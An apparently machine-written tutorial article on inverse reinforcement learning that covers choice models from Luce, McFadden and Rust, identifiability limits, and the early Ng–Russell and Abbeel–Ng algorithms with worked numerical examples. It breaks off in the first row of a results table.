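# Inverse reinforcement learning: recovering rewards from behaviour, and the exp(R) model of how behaviour is sampled

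## What inverse reinforcement learning asks

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. The agent may be a person, an animal or a machine, and its goals are expressed as a reward function, which gives a number to each thing that can happen to the agent, higher for better. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down the reward, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as possible. Chess suits this method because a win can count 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Most tasks have no such ready-made scores. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. It is hard to say what the reward should be, but fairly easy to show the robot what to do.

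Ng and Russell (2000) first stated the problem formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They thought a solution could let a machine learn a skill by watching an expert, or let a scientist find out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising. Many authors call the observed agent the expert, but "demonstrator" is safer because many demonstrators are not very good at what they do.

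### States, actions and values

Nearly all IRL research describes the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). For a driver who crosses the same city every evening, the *states* are the junctions, and the *actions* at each junction are the roads out of it. *Transition probabilities* p(s′|s, a) give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, which may be uncertain because a road could be closed. The *reward* R(s, a, s′) scores each step, here as minus the number of minutes it takes. A *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now is worth 8.1 today. "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and action.

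A *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Always taking the ring road is a policy, and so is tossing a coin at every junction. A *trajectory* τ is one sequence of states and actions, such as one evening's drive. Its *return* R(τ) is the sum of the discounted rewards along the way. At γ = 0.9, a drive with steps of 5, 4 and 10 minutes has a return of −(5 + 3.6 + 8.1) = −16.7.

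Two functions look ahead. The value V(s) is the return that the agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows a given policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the same expectation with the first action fixed as a:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

Suppose the driver has reached the last junction before home. The highway takes 10 minutes on four evenings out of five and 30 minutes on the fifth; the side streets always take 15. Then Q is −14 for the highway and −15 for the side streets. A driver who tosses a coin to choose has a V of −14.5, and one who always picks the highway has −14, the best possible. V\* and Q\* denote values computed assuming that every later choice is optimal.

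The field also uses two quantities from information theory. *Entropy*, H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), measures how unpredictable a choice is. With natural logarithms, a coin toss between two roads has an entropy of 0.69, a 90–10 split has 0.33, and always taking the same road has zero. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, Σ p log(p/q), measures how far a distribution p departs from another, q, and is zero only when the two are identical. It is 0.37 from the 90–10 split to the coin toss but 0.51 in the opposite direction, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

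### From behaviour back to reward

Reinforcement learning produces a policy from a complete MDP, while IRL starts from an MDP with the reward missing. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes the task as finding the reward function that best explains a demonstrator's behaviour, given the environment and either the demonstrator's policy or a set of recorded trajectories. Its running example is a car about to merge onto a crowded freeway. Nobody can write out what a driver would do in every contingency, but a program can use existing recordings of traffic on entry ramps to estimate how drivers weigh safety against speed. The classical methods assume the transition probabilities are known, while some later ones use only the recorded steps.

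A simpler alternative to IRL is to copy the driver directly, which is called behaviour cloning. It is the simplest kind of imitation learning, the general term for learning from demonstrations, and many authors count IRL as another kind. A behaviour-cloning program fits a policy by ordinary supervised learning, with each recorded state as the input and the recorded action as the correct output. It needs no reward, no model of the environment and no explanation of why the demonstrator acted as it did.

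Small errors can carry a cloned policy into states the demonstrator never visited. It has no examples to follow there, so it makes larger errors and drifts further. Engineers call this covariate shift. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that learns to drive across a city from example routes. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a certain junction, but this doesn't help at a junction missing from the examples. A robot that has instead learned to prefer fast roads with few stop signs can plan a route through streets it has never seen.

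The same reasoning applies when the environment or the agent's body changes. Arora and Doshi repeat Stuart Russell's argument that a reward is inherently more portable than a policy, because even a slight change in the transition probabilities can make a learned policy useless while leaving the goal unchanged. A 2018 experiment described by Rawat and Rust supports this. Researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" at test time. An ant that had learned by imitation failed completely, whereas a reward recovered from demonstrations allowed the ant to develop a new crawling gait. A recovered reward may still not transfer, because several rewards may fit the data and lead to the same behaviour in the old environment but different behaviour in the new one.

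Economists estimate rewards for a related purpose, to predict what people would do under conditions that have never existed. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied too little for historical data to show how Danes would respond to a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues, whose 2022 study Rawat and Rust summarise, estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the existing tax, then computed what the same owners would do under different taxes, which a model that only copied their present behaviour could not have predicted. In the model, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on gasoline left most citizens better off, raised more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

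An agent that learns the demonstrator's reward also knows what the demonstrator was trying to achieve and can try to achieve it better, whereas a cloned policy inherits the demonstrator's mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) credits Syed and Schapire with showing in 2007 that a method of this family might find a policy that outperforms the human's.

These purposes do not all require the same accuracy. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that someone who only wants good imitation need not care whether the inferred reward matches the demonstrator's real intentions, as long as it helps with the imitation. For someone who wants to know what a person prefers, a false reward is a failure even if it produces the right behaviour.

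### Why behaviour is not enough

A record of behaviour contains only states and actions. To infer a reward from it, an observer has to assume some rule by which a reward produces a policy. This rule is called the behavioural model, and every IRL method has one, whether or not its designers discuss it. The simplest model is that the demonstrator always acts optimally. That is hard to believe of people, who make mistakes and have limited information. It also allows a reward of zero everywhere to explain any behaviour, because every policy is optimal under that reward. According to Skalse and Abate, most current algorithms assume either optimality or one of two models in which better actions are more likely but not certain.

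Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the behavioural model cannot in general be learned from the same data as the reward. Different pairs of reward and planning method can produce the same policy. Observing the agent in more environments does not identify the true pair, and neither does a preference for simple explanations, which cannot distinguish the true pair from others that would lead to very bad decisions. The observer also needs an assumption about what the agent's reasoning ought to look like, which cannot come from observation alone.

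### One choice among three actions

A single choice with no future shows both how the inference works and how much rests on the model. A demonstrator chooses again and again among actions A, B and C, whose rewards are 2, 1 and 0. Assume the softmax rule, which has its own history in psychology and economics:

P(a) = exp(βR(a)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(βR(a)).

The *inverse temperature* β sets how strongly the demonstrator favours actions with higher reward. At β = 0 the demonstrator picks at random, and at large β it almost always picks the best action. The *partition function* Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. With β = 1, Z is 7.389 + 2.718 + 1 = 11.107.

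| Action | Reward R | exp(R) | Probability | Log of probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | −0.41 |
| B | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | −1.41 |
| C | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | −2.41 |

An observer sees only the choices. Out of a thousand, say, 665 are A, 245 are B and 90 are C. Taking logarithms of the softmax rule gives

log P(a) = βR(a) − log Z,

and since Z is the same for all three actions, it drops out of any comparison: log P(A) − log P(B) = β(R(A) − R(B)). Here log(665/245) and log(245/90) both come to 1.00. If the observer knows that β is 1, then A beats B by one unit of reward and B beats C by one unit.

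The precision of such an estimate depends on how often the rarer of the two actions appears, so the method is weakest on actions the demonstrator takes care to avoid. The standard error on the gap between B and C is about 0.12 with a thousand choices but about 0.39 with a hundred, which is large compared with a true gap of 1. If C never appears in the sample, its estimated log-probability is minus infinity, and so is its estimated reward.

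More data would fix that, but no amount would reveal the level of the rewards, because rewards of 102, 101 and 100 produce the same three probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. Adding a hundred to each reward multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels when we divide by Z. The choices therefore cannot show whether the demonstrator enjoys all three options or dislikes them all.

Behaviour also doesn't determine the scale of the rewards. β and R enter the formula only as a product, so rewards of 2, 1 and 0 with β = 1 fit as well as rewards of 20, 10 and 0 with β = 0.1. A careful person with mild preferences can therefore behave the same way as a careless person with strong ones. Researchers often fix β at 1 and let the fitted rewards account for any difference. This doesn't affect predictions of the same choices, but using the rewards to compare how much two people care assumes that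 both have the same β. Behaviour does determine the ratios of reward differences, so the step from C to B is as large as the step from B to A whatever β is.

These results hold only under the softmax rule. Two other rules fit the frequencies of the same thousand choices just as perfectly but imply different rewards. If the demonstrator is strictly optimal, sometimes picking each of the three actions means valuing them equally, so their rewards are equal. If the demonstrator instead favours actions with lower rewards, with weights exp(−R), the inferred rewards are 0, 1 and 2, which reverses the true order.

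Two observers who agree on the softmax formula can infer the same rewards from the same data, yet reach opposite conclusions about whether the demonstrator would benefit from a helper who always picks A. If choices of B and C are slips, the demonstrator earns 1.58 per choice on average, as does a perfect copy, and the helper raises the average to 2. Economists usually interpret the choices differently, as Rawat and Rust explain. They assume that the demonstrator always picks the best option, but that each option's worth includes a temporary component the observer cannot see. For example, a driver may prefer the side street today because of an errand. If these hidden components average zero and follow a suitable distribution, the choice probabilities are identical. The demonstrator's true average is then log Z, or 2.41, and the helper lowers it to 2.

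The logarithm is harder to interpret when choices affect what happens later. Rawat and Rust show that if a demonstrator follows the softmax rule at each step, the log-odds between two actions give the difference in their Q values, and Q combines the reward of the present step with everything expected afterwards. They also warn of the "trivial estimator", which takes log π(a|s) itself as the reward. It can be computed whenever every action has some chance of being chosen, and it reproduces the observed behaviour perfectly, but in general it is not the true reward. The question is when the logarithm of a probability can legitimately be interpreted as a reward.

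## The softmax choice rule in psychology and economics, 1959–1987

Psychologists and economists had studied that question for single choices decades before IRL existed. Psychologists derived the softmax rule from a condition on how choices change when options are added or removed. Economists derived it by assuming that a person always picks the best option, partly for reasons an observer cannot see. Both derivations rest on an assumption that fails when some options are near-copies of others.

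### Luce's axiom

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published a short, influential book, *Individual Choice Behavior*. Its choice axiom leads to what Decision Science News calls the ratio rule. Each option has a positive strength, and the probability of choosing it is its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths. The rule rests on the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the condition that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. If a diner picks soup three times as often as salad when those are the only options, soup must still be three times as likely as salad after the kitchen adds melon. Luce later suggested that the axiom was perhaps strongest as a "canon of probabilistic rationality".

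The ratio rule does not yet contain an exponential. A diner who values soup at 3 and salad at 1, and picks each in proportion to its value, satisfies IIA perfectly well. The exponential needs a further assumption, that the odds depend only on the *difference* in value. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, restates the argument, which goes back to Luce's book. Write ψ(d) for the odds in favour of an option worth d more than its rival. Take three options, with A worth d₁ more than B, and B worth d₂ more than C. The odds of A against C equal the odds of A against B times the odds of B against C, so

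ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂).

Adding differences therefore multiplies odds. Suppose a difference of one unit gives odds of 3 to 1. Two units must then give 9 to 1, and half a unit must give √3 to 1, or about 1.73, because two half-units have to multiply to 3. The same reasoning gives odds of 3^d for every fraction d. If a larger difference always means higher odds, the odds at any other d must lie between those at nearby fractions, so ψ(d) = 3^d everywhere, or exp(βd) with β = log 3 ≈ 1.10. Dividing by a total Z so that the probabilities add up to one gives the softmax rule, P(a) = exp(βv(a)) / Z.

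The argument depends on the third option. With only two options, almost any rule that favours the better one by an amount depending on the difference between them satisfies IIA, including a rule based on the normal distribution. IIA therefore gives no reason to prefer the exponential for a person who only ever compares two things at a time.

### A chooser who never makes a mistake

Luce's derivation does not explain why anyone would pick the option with the lower value. In work published in 1973, the economist Daniel McFadden proposed that people choose the option with the highest utility at that moment, but that an observer can model only part of that utility. Each option has a utility v(a) + ε(a), where v(a) is the part the observer can model and ε(a), called a shock, is the hidden component from the three-action example. A person picks an option with a lower v(a) when the shocks make its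 total the highest. McFadden gave the shocks a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, for which the probability of a shock below x is exp(−e^(−x)).

The softmax rule follows in a few lines. Suppose the shock to option a is x. Option a beats a rival b if b's shock is below x + v(a) − v(b), which has probability exp(−e^(−x) × e^(v(b) − v(a))). Because the shocks are independent, we can multiply these probabilities over all the rivals, and then average over the possible values of x. With the substitution t = e^(−x), the average becomes

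P(a) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−tS) dt = 1/S, where S = Σ exp(v(b) − v(a)), summed over all options b.

Multiplying the numerator and denominator by exp(v(a)) gives the softmax rule with β = 1. Dividing the shocks by β gives the general rule, so a larger β here means that factors the observer can't see have less effect on the choice.

The same algebra shows that the highest total utility also has a Gumbel distribution, shifted up by log Z. Its average is therefore log Z when the shocks average zero, which gives the 2.41 in the three-action example.

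The agent in this model behaves optimally given the shocks, as van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) note in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. The probabilities come from the observer's ignorance of the shocks, not from mistakes by the agent. Someone who could see the shocks would predict every choice.

Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment...*, showed that McFadden's choice of the Gumbel distribution was the only one that satisfies IIA when the shocks are independent and identically distributed and there are at least three options. Other kinds of hidden variation can easily break IIA. In an example from Pitis, option a is worth 2 or 5 with equal chance, and option b is worth 0 or 4. Option a wins in three of the four combinations, so the odds of a over b are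 3 to 1. If we add an option c that is always worth 3, it wins one of the combinations that a had won and none that b had won, so the odds fall to 2 to 1.

Yellott also found a weaker condition that gives the same result. It requires that choice probabilities stay the same when every option is offered in the same number of copies. Gumbel shocks meet this condition because the largest of k such shocks is also a Gumbel shock, shifted up by log k, so every option gains the same amount. The condition does not cover cases where only one option is copied.

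*A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection of Menus*, by Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, notes that every logistic regression on choice data assumes the rule, and that neuroscientists and psychologists use it under the name "softmax". Economists have since derived it another way. In a 2015 model by Matejka and McKay, summarised by Rawat and Rust, learning about the options is costly, and people who acquire the optimal amount of information choose with softmax probabilities.

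### Harold Zurcher's buses

McFadden's model describes a single decision that has no effect on later ones. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, extended it to decisions with lasting consequences, using the choices of Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month, Zurcher decided whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. A replacement cost between $7,500 and $9,500, depending on the type of bus. Keeping an old engine meant higher running costs and more risk of a breakdown that would annoy passengers. Zurcher supplied about ten years of odometer readings and repair diaries for 162 buses, and Rust fitted the model to 8,156 monthly decisions from 104 of them.

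Zurcher replaced engines at anything from 82,400 to 387,300 miles. If only mileage mattered, the best policy would be to replace every engine once it passed a fixed mileage. Rust explained the variation by assuming that Zurcher knew things that were not in the records, such as a failed component, which would make keeping the engine less attractive that month, or a full workshop, which would make replacing it less attractive. Rust thought it would be inconsistent to add random error to the mileage threshold instead, because the model would first assume that Zurcher optimises and then explain the data by random departures from the optimum.

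With x for the mileage since the last replacement, c(x) for the monthly running cost and RC for the cost of a replacement, the reward is −c(x) + ε(keep) for keeping the engine and −RC − c(0) + ε(replace) for replacing it. Zurcher picks the action with the larger total of Q and shock:

V(x, ε) = max over a of [Q(x, a) + ε(a)].

To value the future, Zurcher has to average over next month's shocks, which are still unknown. The average of the best of several options with Gumbel shocks is a log-sum-exp, as the calculation for a single choice showed, so the maximum disappears:

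V(x) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(x, a)), where Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + γ × expected V(next x),

and r(x, a) is the reward without its shock. V(x) is now a *soft value*, and the probability of each action is a softmax over Q. Suppose β = 1 and Q is −10 for keeping the engine and −11 for replacing it. The soft value is −9.69, which is better than either, because Zurcher will sometimes have a good reason to replace. Keeping has a probability of 73%, so the average Q is −10.27. The remaining 0.58 is the average hidden benefit of whichever action Zurcher picks, and it equals the entropy of a 73–27 split. Rawat and Rust show that this holds in general. IRL researchers later reached the same equations by rewarding entropy directly.

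The averaging works only if each month's shocks are drawn afresh and depend on the past only through the current mileage. This is a strong assumption, because a workshop that is full this month may well still be full next month. Rust tested the assumption and found no strong evidence against it for the older buses but clear evidence against it for the newer ones.

Rust estimated the costs with a program that proposed values for them, solved the soft Bellman equation, computed the probability of all Zurcher's recorded decisions, and adjusted the values to maximise that probability. Operations researchers usually start from known costs and derive the best policy. Rust described the bus study as solving the "inverse" problem, thirteen years before Ng and Russell's paper.

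Behaviour alone gives the costs only in units of the hidden shocks, which is the scale problem of the three-action example. Rust used the actual price of replacing an engine to convert those units to dollars. A replacement on the newer buses cost $9,499, and the model estimated it at 11.73 units, so one unit was worth $810. In dollars, monthly running costs rose by a little under $4 for every 5,000 miles on the newer buses, compared with $1.70 on the older ones. This difference explained why Zurcher replaced the newer engines about 57,600 miles sooner even though each replacement cost about 25% more. But the hidden shocks have a standard deviation of about $1,000, several times the extra monthly running cost of a bus with 300,000 miles on its engine, so much of what the model has to explain depends on factors Rust could not observe.

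It was harder to establish whether Zurcher planned ahead. When Rust assumed that running costs rise in a straight line, a model with γ = 0.9999 fitted better than a short-sighted one with γ = 0. The p-value for the older buses was 0.053. Ferrall (2021) reprocessed the raw data in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* and got 0.078. The paper's replication data cover all six of Rust's main tests, with p-values essentially the same as the originals.

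The bigger difficulty is the assumption that costs rise in a straight line with mileage. When Rust let them follow a cubic curve, the forward-looking and short-sighted models fitted the older buses almost equally well. An analyst cannot infer the discount factor from behaviour without already knowing something about the reward. Rust had other evidence for the forward-looking model. By Rust's estimates, a short-sighted Zurcher would have to believe that monthly running costs on the older buses rise by about $70 for every 5,000 miles, which is implausibly steep. When Rust asked which curves best described the replacement decisions, Zurcher chose those from the forward-looking model, in which the chance of replacement levels off at 7% or 8% a month.

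The choice between the short-sighted and forward-looking models matters because Rust wanted to predict how many engines the company would buy at other prices, and past prices had varied too little to show this directly. Both models predict the same demand at the actual price of parts, $4,343. The short-sighted model predicts more purchases than the forward-looking one at lower prices and fewer at higher prices.

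### How econometrics differs from inverse reinforcement learning

Economists call this line of work dynamic discrete choice. In their survey, Rawat and John Rust find dynamic discrete choice "nearly isomorphic" to maximum causal entropy IRL, a method published in 2010. Both model choices as a softmax over soft values and search for the reward that makes the recorded behaviour most probable. Van der Laan and colleagues treat the two as one statistical model.

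Economists attribute the randomness in choices to the hidden shocks, whereas in IRL the agent itself randomises, and the usual formulation gives it an entropy bonus for doing so. Rawat and Rust object that it is unclear why people should care about the entropy of their own policy when they value the policy only for the rewards it brings.

Economists mostly want predictions, as in the study of the Danish car tax, while engineers want a reward that will train a machine to behave well. Economists have therefore used rewards with a few parameters, for which they can compute standard errors, and solved the decision problem exactly. IRL researchers have preferred flexible rewards and approximate learning methods that handle far more states. According to van der Laan and colleagues, these flexible methods typically lack valid standard errors, while the classical economic methods give valid results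 only if their restrictive assumptions about the reward are correct.

### Red buses and blue buses

The economist Gerard Debreu raised the best-known objection to the softmax rule in a 1960 review, soon after Luce's book appeared. In the usual version of the objection, a commuter travels by car half the time and by red bus half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. IIA keeps the odds between the car and the red bus at 1 to 1, and the two buses are equally attractive, so each of the three options gets a probability of one third. The new bus therefore cuts the car's probability from a half to a third, even though it differs from the old one only in colour. A sensible prediction would leave the car at a half and give each bus a quarter. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) report that researchers have documented systematic violations of Luce's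 model since Debreu's review.

Gumbel shocks fail here because they are assumed to be independent. Someone who doesn't want to take a bus this morning dislikes both colours, so the shocks for the two buses should be almost the same.

In Pitis's version, a language model chooses among eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The softmax rule gives each answer a probability of 1/11, so the ten paraphrases together get about 91%.

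The same mistake can affect rewards inferred from behaviour. Suppose the commuter behaves sensibly and splits the trips 50–25–25 between the car and the two buses. An observer who applies the softmax rule with β = 1 to all three options concludes that the car is worth log 2, or 0.69, more than either bus, while one who counts the buses as a single option concludes that car and bus are worth the same. The inferred reward therefore depends on how the observer lists the options. This is a serious problem when the options are whole trajectories and many of them are nearly identical, as in robotics.

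McFadden's remedy, published in 1978, was the *nested logit* model, which sorts similar options into groups called nests. Within nest k, the softmax rule applies with its own inverse temperature β_k. The nest as a whole competes with the others through its soft value:

P(nest k) ∝ exp(μV_k), where V_k = (1/β_k) log Σ exp(β_k Q(a)), summed over the options in the nest.

The number μ sets how strongly choice favours the better nest. If μ equals β_k for every nest, the model reduces to the ordinary softmax rule. If μ is smaller than β_k, similar options take probability mainly from each other. For Pitis's eleven answers, the paraphrases together get 91% of the probability when μ/β_k is 1, 76% when it is 0.5 and 56% when it is 0.1. Their share approaches 50% as the ratio approaches zero.

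Nested logit does not remove the problem entirely, because IIA still holds inside each nest and someone has to decide which options belong in it. That decision is easy for buses of different colours but harder for answers that agree on the main point and differ in a detail. Pitis suggests checking whether the odds between two actions change when other actions are added or removed.

### Chance and choice

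In Rust's model, the soft value is higher than the average Q because the chooser benefits from shocks that the observer cannot see. That reason does not apply when a designer gives an artificial agent a softmax policy and there are no such shocks. In standard expected utility theory, which von Neumann and Morgenstern set out in the 1940s, a lottery is worth the weighted average of its outcomes. If two actions are each worth 10, tossing a coin between them is therefore also worth 10, whereas their soft value with β = 1 is 10.69.

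Pitis resolves the conflict by separating chance from choice. The weighted average still applies to chance, meaning what the environment does, such as whether a road is closed. For choice, meaning what the agent does, Pitis imposes different axioms. IIA applies to the policy, so the odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their Q values. Better actions must be more likely, and improving an action must never lower the value of the menu, the set of available actions. Under the remaining axiom, Value IIA, the probability of an action depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it. Luce wanted to describe how people choose, whereas Pitis offers these axioms as a standard for how an agent should choose.

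The policy axioms give the softmax rule by Luce's argument. The entropy bonus comes from Value IIA. Let f(p) be the value that a menu loses when we remove an action that is chosen with probability p. The value of a three-action menu must not depend on the order in which we add the actions. Together with the other axioms, this leaves only f(p) = −(1/β) log(1 − p).

Actions A, B and C, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, illustrate the result when β = 1. C alone is worth 0. Adding B, which the agent then picks with probability 0.731, raises the value by 1.313. Adding A, which it then picks with probability 0.665, raises the value by another 1.094. The total of 2.41 is again log Z, and it equals the average reward of 1.58 plus the entropy of the choice, 0.83. Pitis interprets the 0.83 as the value of being able to choose instead of having the same lottery imposed.

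The result depends mostly on Value IIA, which Pitis acknowledges is a strong assumption. The argument for it is that, under the softmax rule, removing an action with a probability of 10% always has the same effect on the other probabilities, so for consistency it should always have the same effect on value. But on the ordinary view, removing one of several equally good actions does not reduce value, however many there are, and someone who holds that view has no reason to accept the argument. Value IIA rules that view out, and Pitis concedes that the axioms do not explain why choice is valuable.

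The doubt is stronger when some options are near-copies of each other. With β = 1, a menu of one paraphrase and one different answer is worth 0.69 more than a single answer. Adding the other nine paraphrases raises this to 2.40, so an agent that follows the axioms should give up 1.7 units of reward to keep nine rewordings of something it could already say. Pitis offers two alternatives to Value IIA, but they are equivalent to it given the remaining axioms, so they have the same consequence.

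None of the axioms determines β, and each applies to one state at a time. A stronger condition would require the relative probability of two whole trajectories to stay the same whatever other trajectories are available. Pitis does not settle whether the state-by-state version implies it.

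## The first algorithms for recovering a reward, 1998–2007

When machine-learning researchers began inferring rewards, most at first assumed that the demonstrator always acts optimally, leaving out the noise that economists had included in their models. Russell (1998) posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) restated it in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and listed the information available to the observer: measurements of the agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs and a model of its environment. They also mention an older version from control theory. Kalman had asked how to recover the objective of a deterministic linear system with quadratic costs, and Boyd and colleagues solved this in 1994.

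### Every reward that explains a policy

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts from a complete policy, with one action for every state, and characterises all the rewards for which that policy is optimal. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, set out the derivation step by step. Suppose the reward R(s) depends only on the state. Write R and V as lists with one entry per state. Let P_π be the table whose row for state s gives the chance of reaching each state next under the observed policy, and let P_a be the same table for an agent that always takes action a. In this notation, the values under the observed policy are

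V = R + γP_πV, and therefore V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when no change of action in any single state would lead to a better next state on average. The reward of the present state is the same whichever action the agent takes, so it drops out of the comparison. What remains is P_πV ≥ P_aV for every action a and every state. Substituting the expression for V gives

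(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

The observer knows everything in front of R, so these are linear inequalities in the unknown rewards, one for each state and alternative action.

As a small example, a cat can lie in a basket, with reward b, or on a windowsill, with reward w. At each step it can stay or move to the other place, and it always goes to the windowsill and stays there. With γ = 0.9, staying on the windowsill for ever is worth w/(1 − 0.9) = 10w, and starting in the basket is worth b + 0.9 × 10w = b + 9w. In both places the cat's action leads to the windowsill and the alternative leads to the basket, so both inequalities reduce to 10w ≥ b + 9w, or w ≥ b.

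Any two equal rewards satisfy this condition, including zero for both places. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies the inequalities in every MDP, because each becomes 0 ≥ 0. An observer could require strict inequalities, but *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that these hold only if the observed policy is the unique optimum, which rules out cases such as a driver with two equally fast routes home. Strict inequalities would not help much anyway, since w = 0.001 and b = 0 would satisfy them.

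### Choosing by margin and simplicity

Ng and Russell therefore added two heuristics for picking one reward from the many that fit. They preferred rewards under which departing from the observed policy is costly, and among those they preferred rewards that are zero in most states. For each state, the margin is the drop in the expected value of the next state if the agent switches to the best alternative action. The method maximises

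(sum of the margins over all states) − λ × (sum of |R(s)| over all states),

subject to the inequalities above and to a limit R_max on the size of any reward. Without the limit there might be no best answer, because doubling every reward doubles every margin. This is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly even with thousands of unknowns.

For the cat, both margins equal w − b, so the program maximises 2(w − b) − λ(|w| + |b|). If R_max is 1 and λ is below 2, the solution is w = 1 and b = −1. If λ is above 2, the penalty outweighs the margins and both are zero. Zhu and colleagues prove that every such problem has a critical λ above which the solution is zero reward everywhere, and they search for a value just below it to get the simplest nontrivial reward.

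The cat's behaviour gives no reason to think it dislikes the basket. The program returns b = −1 only because that widens the margin, and it would have returned b = 0 if the designer had ruled out negative rewards. The heuristics are reasonable guesses about what rewards tend to look like, but they are not evidence about this cat.

A program cannot list the inequalities for infinitely many states. Parr (2024) explains in *Learning From Observing Behavior* that Ng and Russell therefore checked a sample of states and wrote the reward as a weighted sum of chosen functions. Because there might be no such sum that made the policy exactly optimal, they penalised violations of the inequalities instead of forbidding them. A third algorithm needed only recorded trajectories, which it used to estimate how well the demonstrator would do under a proposed reward. Parr calls it not very practical or efficient,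 but an important first step.

Ng and Russell tried their methods on three small problems, and the programmer Shaz-5 describes and reimplements these in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*. In the first, an agent travels from the lower-left corner of a 5 × 5 grid to the upper-right, with a 30% chance at each step of moving in a random direction. In the second, the "mountain car" task, a car must reach the top of a hill and loses one point for every step; the fitted reward is a sum of 26 bell-shaped functions of the car's position. The third is a continuous version of the grid, with a reward of 1 in one corner square and 0 elsewhere. Shaz-5's recovered rewards closely approximated the true reward in the grid, captured its structure in the mountain car and were reasonable in the continuous version. These are favourable tests, though, because each task has a single goal and the methods'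 heuristics favour rewards of that kind.

Zhu and colleagues solved the linear program for a 16 × 16 grid in 1.65 seconds. The cosine similarity between the recovered and true rewards was 0.85, where 1 means identical up to scale and a random reward would score about 0. The optimal policies under the two rewards agreed in 94% of states. The inequalities guarantee that the observed policy is optimal under the recovered reward, so the other 6% are presumably ties between equally good actions.

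### Matching the expert without finding the reward

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a machine could perform as well as an expert without finding the expert's reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where the designer chooses the features φ and only the weights w are unknown. Each feature is a number between 0 and 1. One feature might be 1 when a car is in the right-hand lane and 0 otherwise, and another might be 1 during a collision.

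The *feature expectations* of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that it can expect to collect:

μ(π) = expected value of Σ γᵗφ(sₜ).

Since the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's expected return is w·μ(π), the same weighted sum of its feature expectations (the features' expected totals). Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore have equal expected returns whatever the weights are. If the feature expectations are close and the weights are bounded, the returns are close too. Suppose the expert's totals for the right lane and for collisions are 6.00 and 0.10, and the learner's are 5.97 and 0.14. The distance between them is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. If the squared weights sum to at most 1, the two returns differ by at most 0.05.

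To find a matching policy, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm builds up a collection of candidates:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy in the collection by the largest possible margin t, keeping the sum of squared weights at or below 1.
3. If t is no larger than a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

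The algorithm finds the weights with the same calculation that a support vector machine uses to find the widest gap between two sets of points. It compares the expert only with the policies it has generated so far, because even a 5 × 5 grid with four actions has about 10¹⁵ deterministic policies, too many to check. Parr points out that this technique usually has no guarantee of finishing quickly, but Abbeel and Ng proved a limit on the number of rounds that grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

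When the algorithm stops, whatever the true weights are, at least one policy in the collection has a return within ε of the expert's. The designer can inspect the collection and pick a policy, or the machine can pick one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average feature expectations within ε of the expert's.

Abbeel and Ng also bounded the number of demonstrations that suffice. With 15 features, their formula gives about 19,000 demonstrations for a 95% chance of coming within a tenth of the largest possible return. In an experiment on a 128 × 128 grid divided into 64 regions, most of them without reward, a few trajectories were enough to approach the expert's performance. A program that copied the expert's action in states seen in the demonstrations and moved at random elsewhere needed many more.

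In the best-known experiment, one of the authors drove a simulated car along a three-lane highway at 56 miles per hour, faster than all the other traffic. The car could use any lane or drive off the road on either side. The author demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, some deliberately dangerous. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds per style, and the researchers then chose a policy by inspection. The table shows the share of time in collision and the weight on collisions in the reward that produced the chosen policy.

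| Style | Demonstration | Learned policy | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.077 |
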